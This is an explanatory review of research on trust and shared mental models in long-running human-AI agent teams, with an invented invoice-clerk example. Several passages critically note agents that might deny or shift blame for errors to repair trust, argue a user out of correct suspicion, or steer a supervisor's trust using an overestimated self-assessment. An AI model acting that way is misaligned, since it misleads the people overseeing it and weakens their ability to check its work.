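# Trust and shared mental models in human-agent teams over long periods

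## What trust and shared mental models mean in a team of people and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with some independence. It may be software, such as a program that processes a company's invoices, or a robot. A human-agent team has at least one person and at least one agent who depend on each other's work and work towards a common goal. Researchers who study these teams borrow two ideas from research on human teams, trust and shared mental models. Trust influences how much of the work people are willing to leave to someone else. Team members have a shared mental model when they understand the task and each other in compatible ways, which lets them coordinate without discussing every step.

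Shneiderman argued in 2021 that calling software a teammate misleads and disappoints the people who use it. He preferred words like "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the person is in charge. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of research for the National Academies, focused mainly on military operations, considers this objection but keeps the word "team". It counts something as a team member if it has its own role that depends on the roles of others. A search dog qualifies, though nobody mistakes it for a person, while a soldier's map and helmet do not, even though they improve his performance. Under this definition, being a team member doesn't imply equal ability or equal authority.

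### Trust, reliance and calibration

In management research, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not she can monitor or control it. Being vulnerable means that she has something to lose. Trust is an attitude, and it carries no risk until she acts on it. Reliance is the act of leaving a task or decision to another team member, which an observer can see.

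The two come apart easily. Suppose a woman is going away for a week and somebody has to feed her cat. Her neighbour has let her plants die twice, but nobody else is in town, so she gives him the key and points a camera at the food bowl. She relies on him without trusting him. She would trust her sister with the cat for a year, but her sister lives three hours away and she doesn't ask. That is trust without reliance. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about offices: a lack of alternatives, or a boss who will punish any misconduct, can produce cooperation between people who do not trust each other at all. They add a rule for when trust turns into action. A person takes the risk when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation, so she may hand over a trivial task on very little trust. It follows that a record of somebody accepting nearly everything an agent produces is a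 record of reliance. She may trust it, or she may have a deadline. (Questionnaires try to get at the attitude directly, with problems of their own.)

Trustworthiness is a property of the member being trusted. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). Ability is specific to a domain: a manager may trust an engineer to do an analysis but not to deal with an important customer. Their model concerns how trustworthy a member seems, which may differ from how trustworthy the member is. Calibration is the match between the two. Overtrust means thinking a member more trustworthy than it is, and undertrust is the opposite.

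A person who knows only an agent's average accuracy can still trust it too much or too little on particular tasks. In an invented example, a clerk works with an agent that codes 100 invoices a week, 80 domestic and 20 in foreign currencies. The agent gets 95% of the domestic invoices right and 60% of the foreign ones, so it codes 88 of the 100 correctly (76 plus 12). If the clerk assumes it is right about 88% of the time, she is correct on average, but she slightly undertrusts it on domestic invoices and badly overtrusts it on foreign ones.

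Well-calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good results. The National Academies committee reports that experiments on this have produced conflicting results, and cites Chiou and Lee's (2021) explanation that calibration makes no difference where the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. If the clerk misreads the same foreign invoices as the agent, she gains nothing by doing them herself. She can also sensibly rely on an agent that does a job worse than she would when that frees her for something more important.

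Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. They point out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. An invoice agent is a less clear case, but because the condition is about perception, a person who treats the agent as choosing what it does already meets it. Lee and See's 2004 definition, which the National Academies committee adopts, leaves out volition. It describes trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Ability applies easily to software, but benevolence and integrity apply only as patterns of conduct, meaning whether the agent reports its work accurately and whether its actions serve the people it works for when nobody is looking.

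### Mental models, shared and otherwise

A mental model is a person's understanding of how something behaves, which they use to explain and predict it. Mental models are simplified, and they can be useful even when they are wrong. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022) repeats Norman's example of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary and never correct the habit because it always works.

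Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse extended the idea to teams in work they published in 1993. As Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, summarise the proposal, a team is most likely to be effective when its members share four models:

- the equipment they work with;
- the task, meaning its procedures, strategies, contingencies and surrounding conditions;
- the team's interaction, meaning who is responsible for what and how members normally deal with each other;
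- the team itself, meaning each member's knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses.

Later researchers group the first two as "taskwork" and the last two as "teamwork". In the clerk's office, taskwork covers what makes an invoice valid and what the ledger software does with it. Teamwork covers who approves large sums and the agent's weakness with foreign currencies.

Team members need expectations that fit where their jobs meet, so "shared" is a slightly misleading word if it suggests identical mental models. A pilot must know when the navigator will give the next heading and in what form, but need not know how the navigator worked it out. If each carried the other's whole picture of the job, they would lose the advantage of specialising. Jonker and colleagues, whose 2010 analysis Andrews and colleagues discuss, therefore look at whether members' models produce mutually compatible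 expectations. The amount of overlap a team needs may also change. In settings ranging from avionics troubleshooting to undergraduate studies, Cooke and colleagues found in 1998 that teams often became less specialised over time and more accurate about each other's roles, and that this went with better performance.

Compatible expectations can still be false ones. Similarity is how far members' models agree with each other; accuracy is how far they agree with the facts. On some matters only similarity counts. It makes no difference on which side people pass in a corridor, so long as they all choose the same one. On others there is a right answer, and a team can miss it in perfect harmony. Here are the clerk and her agent again, with five questions about their work:

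| Question | Clerk's answer | Agent's stored answer | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which currency does the main supplier bill? | Euros | Euros | Dollars, since March |
| Who approves sums above 10,000? | Department head | Department head | Finance director, since the reorganisation |
| Who checks the tax codes? | The agent | The agent | Nobody; an update removed the agent's tax tool |
| What happens to an invoice without an order number? | It waits | It waits | It waits |
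| How long is the payment term? | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

The clerk and the agent agree on all five answers, so similarity is 100%, but only two of the answers are true, so accuracy is 40%. One error arose because the work changed, one because the people changed, and one because the agent changed. All three are examples of drift, which is gradual change that makes an earlier understanding wrong without anyone noticing. Agreement helps to hide drift. If the clerk and the agent had given different answers on currency, they would have discovered the mismatch with the first invoice from that supplier, and somebody would have looked up the right answer. This is consistent with a 2011 study by Van den Bossche and colleagues, in which arguing out different interpretations was associated with the growth of shared models in teams.

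Common ground, a related term from the study of conversation, means what the parties know they both know. They build it by asking, acknowledging and correcting. The clerk and the agent in the table have matching answers but may have no common ground, because neither has checked what the other's answer is.

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a PC combat simulation. Pairs with more similar models of the task or the team coordinated better and, as a result, performed better. Lim and Klein studied 71 combat teams of seven or eight soldiers in the Singapore army. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier rated how closely pairs of statements about the team's work were related. Three weeks later, assessors scored every team on six military tasks. The similarity of the soldiers'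 task and team models each predicted these scores, as did the models' accuracy.

Other studies give more mixed results on accuracy. Of three earlier studies that Lim and Klein review, one found that teams with more accurate mental models performed better. The other two found no such effect, although in one of them the best teams had teamwork models that were both similar and good. The way accuracy is measured may partly explain the mixed results. The Singapore study measured it by closeness to the averaged opinion of three army captains, who agreed with each other noticeably less about teamwork (an average similarity of 0.59) than about taskwork (0.71).

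### How trust and understanding depend on each other

Trust in a team member can match that member's actual abilities only as closely as the mental model behind it does. The clerk who thinks of the agent only as "88%" needs a better model of it before she can trust it well. Once she knows that the agent is weak on foreign currencies, she can read the twenty foreign-currency invoices and leave the domestic ones alone.

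What she learns about the agent also depends on her trust, because trust affects how much she checks. Mayer and colleagues describe a loop in which people rely on someone, see the outcome, and revise their view of his ability, benevolence and integrity. But she can only learn from outcomes she sees. Suppose she trusts the agent enough to check only five invoices a week, chosen at random. On average one of the five is foreign, so in ten weeks she sees ten foreign invoices, about four of them wrong, and forty domestic ones, about two of them wrong. Around then she might begin to notice the pattern, but roughly 76 faulty foreign invoices have already gone out without her seeing them. A colleague who trusted the agent less and read everything would have seen eight faulty foreign invoices in the first week, but would have done most of the work twice. Somebody who distrusted the agent so much that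 she never used it would learn nothing about it, so her undertrust could last indefinitely.

Checking on people has side effects that partly disappear with agents. Mayer and colleagues cite older work in which closely watched employees felt insulted and retaliated, which gave their supervisor reason to watch them more. An invoice program can't take offense, so this problem doesn't arise. Their other warning applies more readily to agents. Under strong controls, a member may behave well because of the controls, so good behavior is weaker evidence of what the member would do without them.

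There is little direct evidence linking shared understanding to trust in mixed teams. Andrews and colleagues report one study, by Hanna and Richards in 2018, in which people who felt that they shared an understanding with a virtual character also trusted it more. Shared understanding of the task mattered slightly more than shared understanding of the team. The participants rated the shared understanding themselves, so the result may partly reflect a tendency to rate a teammate they like highly on every question.

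### When a member is an agent

When applied to an AI agent, words such as "know" and "understand" refer to stored representations (a memory file, a plan, whatever training has left in the system's parameters) and the behaviour these produce, with no claim about experience. The National Academies committee uses even "self-awareness" this way, to mean only that a system tracks its own performance and limits. It also points out that understanding may be shallower than the human kind and still be useful. Dogs, for example, probably have a theory of their handler's behaviour but not of the handler's beliefs, and the pair still work well together. The committee lists how effective a team can be with an AI system of that sort among its open questions.

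The agent also needs a model of the person, which designers have often left out. According to Andrews and colleagues, an AI system built for one task generally makes no inferences about the people using it. Suppose the clerk reads only the items that the agent flags. An agent with a sound model of the task but no record of this habit may still fail at teamwork by putting a serious warning in an ordinary note, where she will never see it.

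Andrews and colleagues point out that two people can adapt to each other, but when an agent's behaviour is fixed, only the person can adapt. For that part of the work, having similar mental models means that the person has an accurate one, because there is only one correct set of expectations about the agent. If the agent accumulates memory or receives updates, the correct expectations change too, and the person may not be notified.

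The 2022 review's claim that an AI cannot easily fill in a questionnaire or sit for an interview no longer holds, because language models now do both fluently. Their answers about what an agent will do may still be wrong, however. Two of the review's findings explain why so much work in this area relies on research on human teams. As of 2022, Andrews and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the mental models of both the person and the AI, and no version of the shared-model idea had been quantitatively linked to better performance in mixed teams.

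### Hours, months and years

A session is continuous work lasting hours. An operation is one mission or project, lasting weeks to months. A working relationship lasts months to years and may include many operations. Different things go wrong on each scale. Within a session, the agent may lose an instruction that the clerk gave in the morning. Over an operation, the supplier may change its currency. Over a working relationship, the clerk may leave, or the company may replace the agent with a new version under the old name. Part of what the two sides had learned about each other then describes a clerk or agent who is no longer there. Some sources of trust also develop only over the longer scales. Mayer and colleagues proposed that benevolence matters more as a relationship develops, since evidence of it takes time to collect. Some theorists also describe relationship equity, the goodwill that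 remains from past dealings.

The National Academies committee found in 2022 that research on teamwork had traditionally looked at teams that come together for "hours, not days or weeks", usually in one place and with a rigid structure. It said that knowledge of long-lived, dispersed and changeable teams was limited, and that very little was known about how to assemble them: how to divide the work, manage dependencies and keep enough overlap for members to cover for each other. The committee also objected that trust researchers mostly asked what makes people rely on or comply with a machine, and neglected how trust develops over many interactions.

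Some researchers had, however, watched teams for months. The same review mentions field research on military teams since the 1950s, and studies of nuclear submarine crews and Antarctic expeditions, but those were human crews living at close quarters. A study of a long-lived team can also be short. The Singapore soldiers stayed together for two years, but Lim and Klein measured their mental models only once, in week ten.

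It is uncertain whether the gap has narrowed since 2022. *Enhancing Trust in Human AI Collaboration*, which surveys the factors behind trust in AI, notes rapid growth in research on how trust changes but still finds that "significant gaps remain". More one-hour experiments would not address the committee's complaint, because only studies that follow the same people and the same agents for weeks or longer can do that.

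## Theories of how trust and shared understanding change over time

Few long studies exist, so researchers rely heavily on theory for their ideas about long-term trust. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) proposes a model of how trust forms and changes in teams that last months or years. The model covers software agents as well as robots. It draws on the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples, which followed trust through small exchanges over long periods. Either member of a team can be the one who trusts, so the model applies both to a clerk and to the software agent that handles her invoices.

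### Prediction, error and relationship equity

When a clerk has a new batch of invoices for an agent to code, she first predicts how trustworthy the agent will be, based on what she has seen of its ability, honesty and good will. She weighs the risk, given the checks already in place, and adopts what de Visser and colleagues call a trust stance, an attitude towards leaving this task to this agent. With an open stance, she might accept its coding as it stands or give it access to another ledger, while with a closed one she would do neither.

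The clerk's stance also affects how she and the agent work together. Informal habits are enough if she is comfortable, but if she is uneasy, she may want a formal work agreement that specifies who owes what to whom, and under what condition. For example, the agreement could require the agent to alert the clerk whenever an invoice is in a foreign currency.

After the human and the agent do the work, she compares what she sees with what she predicted. Any gap is a prediction error, and she revises her view of the agent, which changes how she approaches the next batch of work. The agent can do better than she predicted as well as worse, and if she attributes a lucky week to skill, she will trust it too much the week after.

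Over many such rounds, two members accumulate relationship equity, the running balance of their good and bad experiences with each other, which predicts how much goodwill they have for each other. This balance affects how each of them interprets the next event. A failure can change little between members with plenty of goodwill, but even a small one can do real damage if the balance is negative. De Visser and colleagues also expect teams with a higher balance to need fewer formal agreements and corrections.

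This is probably fine in a team whose members don't change, but it is riskier when the agent can change. After a good year, the clerk has dropped most of her checks and is inclined to forgive the problems she does notice, so she could take a long time to realize that the agent has got worse.

The theory is also unclear about how the balance is defined. De Visser and colleagues mostly describe it as benefits minus costs, but when they discuss measuring it, they suggest the area under a curve of the running total over time. These two definitions can give opposite answers. If each good week scores +1 and each bad week −1, three good weeks followed by two bad ones give running totals of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Two bad weeks followed by three good ones give −1, −2, −1, 0 and 1. Both histories end with a balance of 1, but the running totals add up to 9 in the first case and −3 in the second. Under the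 area definition, a bad start lowers the balance far more than the same trouble later.

### Passive and active calibration

In what de Visser and colleagues call passive calibration, a person only watches the agent and adjusts her trust in it. In active calibration, the trusted member compares its view of its own performance with what it thinks the other member believes. If it concludes that the other member is mistaken, it tries to correct them. Trust repair is an attempt to raise trust, typically after a failure, for example with an apology or an explanation. Trust dampening is an attempt to lower trust, for example by warning that a task is beyond the agent's usual range or by admitting to an error that nobody noticed.

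An agent that does this has to predict when it is about to disappoint somebody, and de Visser and colleagues sort the results into four cases. Suppose the agent warns the clerk that it reads faint scans badly. If it then misreads one, the warning was a hit, and the agent can refer back to it. If it reads the scan correctly, the warning was a false alarm, and too many of those may make the clerk trust it less than it deserves. An error without a warning is a miss. De Visser and colleagues think misses may be the most frequent case in practice, and repair matters most after them. In the fourth case, the agent expects no error and makes none, so it doesn't need to do anything.

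All of this depends on how accurately the agent assesses itself. An agent that overrates its ability to read faint scans won't warn the clerk, and when she becomes suspicious, it will try to talk her out of a correct suspicion. De Visser and colleagues define repair as aiming to increase trust, whether or not the agent deserves more. Their repair methods include apologizing, blaming someone else, and denying that an error occurred. They say their model assumes that team members are sincere and benevolent, which is a large assumption to make about a commercial product.

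De Visser and colleagues also deliberately left the measurement of trust unspecified, so that researchers from different disciplines could use the model in their own way, and they said that it was not ready to be implemented computationally. This flexibility makes some of their ten propositions hard to refute. For example, one holds that repair will help if it is well timed and in proportion to the failure, so researchers can always attribute a failed repair to bad timing.

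### Trust as a tally of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a much narrower model that a computer can run. They represent a person's trust at any moment as a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two parameters, α and β, determine its shape, and the predicted level of trust is its average:

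trust = α / (α + β)

Each success by the agent adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The starting values represent a person's attitude before the job begins. Four numbers therefore describe each person: the two starting values and the amounts added for a success and for a failure.

Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three earlier findings. Trust at any moment depends on trust the moment before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience. The arithmetic accounts for part of failure's larger effect. With successes and failures each weighted 1 and a tally of α = 101 and β = 1, one more success raises the estimate by about 0.0001, while a failure lowers it by about 0.01.

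This settling is useful only while the agent stays the same. Suppose the clerk starts with α and β both at 1, so that her estimate is 0.5, and gives every result a weight of 1. The agent codes 100 invoices correctly. Then an update cuts its reliability to 50%, and it codes 10 of the next 20 correctly.

| Point in the record | Estimate with all evidence kept | Estimate with old evidence discounted |
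|---|---|---|
| Before any task | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After 100 successes | 101/102, about 0.99 | about 1.00 |
| After 10 more successes and 10 failures | 111/122, about 0.91 | about 0.56 |

If she keeps all the evidence, she estimates the agent's reliability at 0.91, although it now succeeds on only 50% of tasks. If that rate holds, her estimate will fall to 0.75 only 98 tasks after the update, and to 0.60 only after 398. The longer the agent's good record before the update, the more slowly her estimate falls.

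The right-hand column shows a remedy that Guo and Yang's model does not include. Before adding each new result, the clerk multiplies both α and β by 0.9, so that a result from 20 tasks ago counts for only about 12% of a new one. Her estimate falls to about 0.56 on average. (The order now matters. It is 0.54 or 0.58 if successes and failures alternate, depending on which came last, and 0.35 if the ten failures all came at the end.)

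Discounting also makes her estimate noisier. With the discount, her estimate never rests on more than the equivalent of about 19 equally weighted tasks, however long she has worked with the agent. If the agent is steadily 90% reliable, her discounted estimate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, while an undiscounted one would be off by about 3 points after 100 tasks and 1 point after 1,000. A single failure after a perfect run lowers the discounted estimate from 1.00 to 0.90, so she will often suspect a change that hasn't happened. A discount closer to 1 makes the estimate steadier but slower to reflect real changes. The right choice depends on how often the agent changes, which she usually doesn't know.

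There is a further wrinkle in the level at which trust settles. If the agent's reliability is r, Guo and Yang show that predicted trust approaches

r × (success weight) / (r × (success weight) + (1 − r) × (failure weight))

In this model, trust settles at the agent's reliability, r, only when success and failure have equal weights. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with weights of 20 for success and 50 for failure. With those weights, the trust of somebody who works with a 90% reliable agent settles at about 0.78 and stays there with more experience. This is not necessarily undertrust, because a trust rating of 0.78 need not mean "I expect it to be right 78% of the time". In the experiment that Guo and Yang used, people rated the machine's reliability and their trust in it separately.

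### How well the tally matches what people report

Guo and Yang modelled how 39 people's trust in an automatic detector changed over 100 trials, in a session of about an hour. The participants steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the images the drones sent back, with help from a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They reported their trust after every trial. Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust from the detector's record, the other 38 people's data, that person's own first ten reports and then one report in every ten. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had to run them on the detector's performance record alone, without the human behaviour that one of them normally uses.

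An error of 7 points in 100 is small, but much of the accuracy comes from asking people how much they trust the machine. The error was 0.059 when the model received a report every second trial and 0.085 when it received one every 25 trials. Most people's trust also levelled off during the hour, so repeating a person's last answer might have predicted trust fairly well, but Guo and Yang did not test that rule. The main limitation is that they assumed the machine's ability stayed constant. A good fit under that condition can't show whether, after an agent gets worse, people keep trusting it for as long as the undiscounted tally implies.

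The averages also hide people whose trust doesn't follow this pattern. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. The model would be expected to fit the first type well, because they used the size of its error as one of two sorting criteria. A later study, *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), found the same types in another task, and disbelievers had expected less of automation than the others did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) then used a questionnaire-style profile to predict a person's type before any interaction. The method identified 88% of disbelievers and all the oscillators, but these figures don't show how many Bayesian decision makers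 it misclassified.

Other models group people differently. In a study with 51 participants who supervised a robot, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) classed 59.2% as ambivalent towards its performance, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic, and concluded that both symmetric and asymmetric responses exist. Extra weight on failure is therefore common but far from universal. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats trust as a hidden state, high or low, that a computer infers from what it can observe. The inferred chance of high trust rose with people's own ratings, but that comparison used medians of scores averaged over three trials, which hides much of the disagreement.

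All these models keep a separate record for each agent, but people may not. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with four drones, three that were always right and one that was right 70% of the time. Participants who knew about the faulty drone also checked the three perfect ones more often than people did when all four were perfect. In an office with several agents, the clerk's trust in one agent may fall because another made a mistake.

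### Stored knowledge or interaction

Trust models describe what one member thinks of another. Team members must also coordinate their work, and researchers disagree about what changes when they get better at it. On the stored-knowledge account, which underlies most research on shared mental models, each member's knowledge improves. Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013), in *Interactive team cognition*, reject this starting point. They argue that a team's thinking is an activity inseparable from its context, and that researchers should measure it at the level of the team.

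Cooke and Myers (2009) had earlier explained the idea in *Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield* by comparing a team to a person's senses near a fire. The person sees flames, smells smoke, hears crackling and feels heat, and these senses work together because they respond to the same event. Team members likewise pick up different parts of what is happening. The team depends on getting the right part to the right person in time, and adding up what each member knows does not show how it does this.

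Their case rests on eight years of experiments in which three-person teams ran a simulated drone. The teams kept improving after every member had mastered their own job. Shared knowledge of the task and the team also improved, but mostly early on, so it could not explain the later gains in team skill. The way teams communicated and handled events did change as performance improved. This seems to conflict with the studies by Mathieu and colleagues and by Lim and Klein, in which teams with more similar models did better. Both findings can be true, because similar knowledge may separate good teams from bad ones at a given moment without explaining how a particular team improves from week to week. The drone studies' knowledge tests may also have missed the knowledge that mattered.

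The two accounts lead to different expectations when something disturbs a team:

| Disturbance | If understanding is stored knowledge | If understanding lies in interaction |
|---|---|---|
| An interruption | Harm comes from what members forget and from changes they missed. A good briefing repairs it. | Members must find their rhythm again even if they forgot nothing. Performance dips briefly, and the new habits may be better. |
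| The loss of a member | The team loses what only that member knew. A replacement who learns the same facts fills the gap. | Even a well-briefed replacement disrupts the pattern of exchanges, but adjusting can make the team more flexible. |
| A new task | Members do well if they form accurate models of it. If their old models merely agree, they go wrong together. | Teams used to coordinating in varied situations adapt. Teams drilled in one pattern struggle even if they know the new facts. |

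An experiment by Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2006), reported in *Changes in team composition after a break*, favours the interaction account of how teams respond to interruptions and changes of member. Drone teams returned after shorter or longer breaks, some with their old members and some with a new mix. Longer breaks and new mixes both hurt performance, but only briefly, and the mixed teams then worked together better than before. Gorman and colleagues think the change disrupted settled patterns and left the teams more adaptable. However, the lasting benefit they report is in the quality of teamwork, which they used to measure team cognition, and someone who thinks cognition is stored knowledge wouldn't accept that measure.

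Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, points out that research on changing teams has mostly looked at newcomers, although organisations often lose people and do not replace them. The interaction account is less useful for explaining these losses, because a pattern of exchanges cannot supply a skill that no remaining member has. Research on how whole teams lose skill through disuse during breaks is also still very limited (Arthur et al., 2025).

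Evidence is mixed on what helps teams adapt when their tasks change. Cooke and Myers compare training that prescribes a pattern of coordination with training that repeatedly disrupts it. Their data suggest that teams learn a prescribed pattern quickly but gain little flexibility, whereas disruptions teach them to adapt. Santos et al. cite studies in which shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what were crucial for adapting to new environments. A team presumably needs both shared knowledge and flexible coordination, because someone has to know that the rules changed and tell the right colleague before the next decision.

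Nearly all of this evidence comes from teams of people. An AI agent allows a sharper test, because an organisation can replace it and give its successor the whole memory file. If stored knowledge is what matters, a clerk who works with the agent should barely notice the change, provided the new agent uses the file equally well. If interaction is what matters, the work should still suffer for a while, because the clerk had learned which of the old agent's notes to take seriously and when to interrupt it, and the new agent words its notes differently.

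### When the agent also judges the person

In most of these theories, the person judges the agent's performance, but an agent that divides up work must also judge the person. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, call this judgment "artificial trust", meaning the agent's belief about how trustworthy a teammate is for a given task in a given context. They don't intend it as a copy of human trust. It has at least two parts, the teammate's competence and willingness to do the task. Willingness can vary by task because people put off work that they find dull or tiring, or that is further away.

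The agent uses the estimate to allocate tasks. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the agent may offer help, take over the task or suggest another division of labour. Somebody has to choose the threshold and decide what the agent should aim for. The best allocation may depend on whether the goal is to satisfy the person, increase the team's output or minimise risk. For example, an agent that always takes the jobs the clerk dislikes will please her, but it may do those jobs badly.

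An agent's estimate of a person's trustworthiness is difficult to check. Centeio Jorge and colleagues say that trustworthiness has no ground truth, so one can only test whether using the estimate improves performance, satisfaction and trust. This seems too pessimistic about competence, since an office can count a clerk's errors. It is more convincing about willingness, because an agent that sees an untouched invoice cannot tell whether the clerk was reluctant or busy.

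The agent's estimate of the clerk also affects her, because it shapes the agent's decisions and explanations, which in turn affect her trust in the agent. Her trust affects how she works, and the agent uses her behaviour as new evidence about her. Under good conditions, this loop lets them correct their views of each other, but it can also settle into a bad arrangement that neither has any reason to change.

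Suppose that a clerk gets 90% of foreign-currency invoices right and an agent gets 60%. The agent estimates the clerk's accuracy as the mean of a Beta distribution, starting with α and β at 1, and passes foreign invoices to her as long as the estimate is at least 0.5. If she gets the first one wrong, which has a one in ten chance of happening, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the agent does the rest itself. The estimate then stays at 1/3 because the agent receives no more evidence about her. Including cases where later errors push the estimate below 0.5, the agent will permanently stop passing invoices to an average of one in nine clerks who are as accurate as she is.

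When an agent with a low opinion of a human teammate's ability takes over the foreign invoices, she may reasonably conclude that it is good at them. If she stops checking its work, she won't discover that she is wrong. She also loses practice, and after a year the agent's low opinion of her may have become accurate. Both act sensibly given what they have seen, but the weaker member is doing the hardest work. De Visser and colleagues expect the feedback loops in their model to reduce miscalibration overall, but that requires a continuing supply of evidence, and here each member's belief prevents them from seeing the evidence against it.

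They recognise that adaptation can go wrong in other ways. Hostile behaviour invites hostile replies, and the exchange gets steadily worse. Members can also fall out of sync, as when one compensates for a failure that the other doesn't know about, gets nothing in return and becomes frustrated, which confuses the other. With an agent, this could happen without frustration. If the clerk quietly corrects the agent's tax codes before they reach the ledger, and the agent judges itself by the ledger, its record looks perfect. It then raises fewer doubts, so the clerk has more to correct. The team's results stay good while the agent increasingly overestimates its own accuracy.

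*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* proposes, as a next step, that the machine estimate a supervisor's trust as they work and adjust its own behaviour to guide that trust to an appropriate level. To know what level is appropriate, the machine needs a correct estimate of its own reliability. For example, if an agent judged itself by a ledger in which a clerk had already corrected its mistakes, it would overestimate its reliability and guide her towards trusting it more.

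## How trust and shared mental models are measured

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they ask people about it, watch how those people treat the agent, or record their heartbeat and sweat while they work. Shared mental models take more effort to measure, because researchers first have to draw out each member's model and then compare the models.

### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers usually reverse the ratings of the unfavourable statements, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 into a single score.

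HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review, finds that Jian and colleagues' scale meets only six of 13 guidelines for a sound scale. The original paper does not define trust and gives no figures for reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues also tested single words, then turned them into statements without explaining how, and may never have tested the statements.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the missing tests of a trust scale. In two studies with 270 people each, participants read descriptions of AI applications such as a self-driving car. The descriptions varied the application's performance in one study and its integrity in the other. For every application, people who read about the better version gave trust scores at least 1.5 standard deviations higher, a large difference. Cronbach's alpha,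 which approaches 1 when people answer a scale's items consistently, was 0.94 in both studies.

A scale can have a high alpha and still measure more than one thing. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch and rate both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and concluded that trust and distrust are separate dimensions. McGrath and colleagues also found two dimensions, and the item "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to each.

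This matters for somebody like the clerk, who has good reason to be confident in her agent on domestic invoices and suspicious of it on foreign ones. If she gives all twelve statements a 6, her averaged score is about 4.3, close to the 4.0 of a newcomer who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout. Separate scores for trust and distrust show the difference, because she scores 6 on both and he scores 4 on both.

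Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found evidence in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings, so a score above the midpoint is weak evidence that somebody trusts a system. Comparing scores between two groups who fill in the same scale is safer.

Körber's 2019 questionnaire has 19 items, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). Some are about the system ("The system works reliably") and others are about its developers ("The developers are trustworthy"). The items about developers are useful for agents that receive updates, since a user might trust the current version without trusting the company not to change it. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 review that counted 30 different scales, along with many single questions that researchers had written for their own studies. This variety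 makes it hard to compare trust across studies.

### Measures of behaviour and of the body

Researchers can also infer trust from behavior, such as how often someone delegates a task to the agent, overrides its answer or checks its work. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the switch rate, which is how often people change to the AI's answer when their own first answer differs from it. It also measures over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

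In an invented example, the clerk codes 100 invoices herself before she sees the agent's version. They disagree on 20. The agent is right on 12 of these and she is right on the other 8. She switches to the agent's answer on 15 of the 20, a switch rate of 75%. She rejects correct advice in only 1 of 12 cases (8%) but accepts wrong advice in 4 of 8 (50%), so her problem is over-reliance.

Suppose a worker processing 100 invoices ends up with an agent's answer on 95 of them, but would have given the same answer without it on 80 of those. An ordinary office log that records only final acceptances would make her look more reliant on the agent than she is. Most offices don't ask people to do the work themselves before seeing the agent's answer, because that defeats the purpose of having an agent, and they often don't know which answers were right until much later.

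Checking is easier to observe, because software can record whether she opened the original invoice and for how long. In laboratories, researchers also track people's eye movements. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* follows up earlier observations that people who trust automation more may look at it less. But people also look less at a machine when they are busy with something else.

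*Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* describes a plan to combine several measures of trust. In its simulated search and rescue task, one person works with two subteams of autonomous agents to find enemies, explosives and trapped civilians. The researchers record how the person uses and monitors the agents and how quickly she responds, along with her heart's electrical activity and her skin conductance, which rises with sweat. They also measure trust separately for individual agents, subteams and the whole team, which is useful where one bad agent might lower trust in the others.

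Bodily signals can be recorded continuously without asking people questions. But a fast heart rate can come from fear that the agent will fail, from hard work or from coffee. The researchers intend to check the new behavioural and physiological measures against questionnaires. If they disagree, it won't be obvious which is wrong.

### How closely stated trust matches reliance

People who report more trust in a machine do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated the two and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low".

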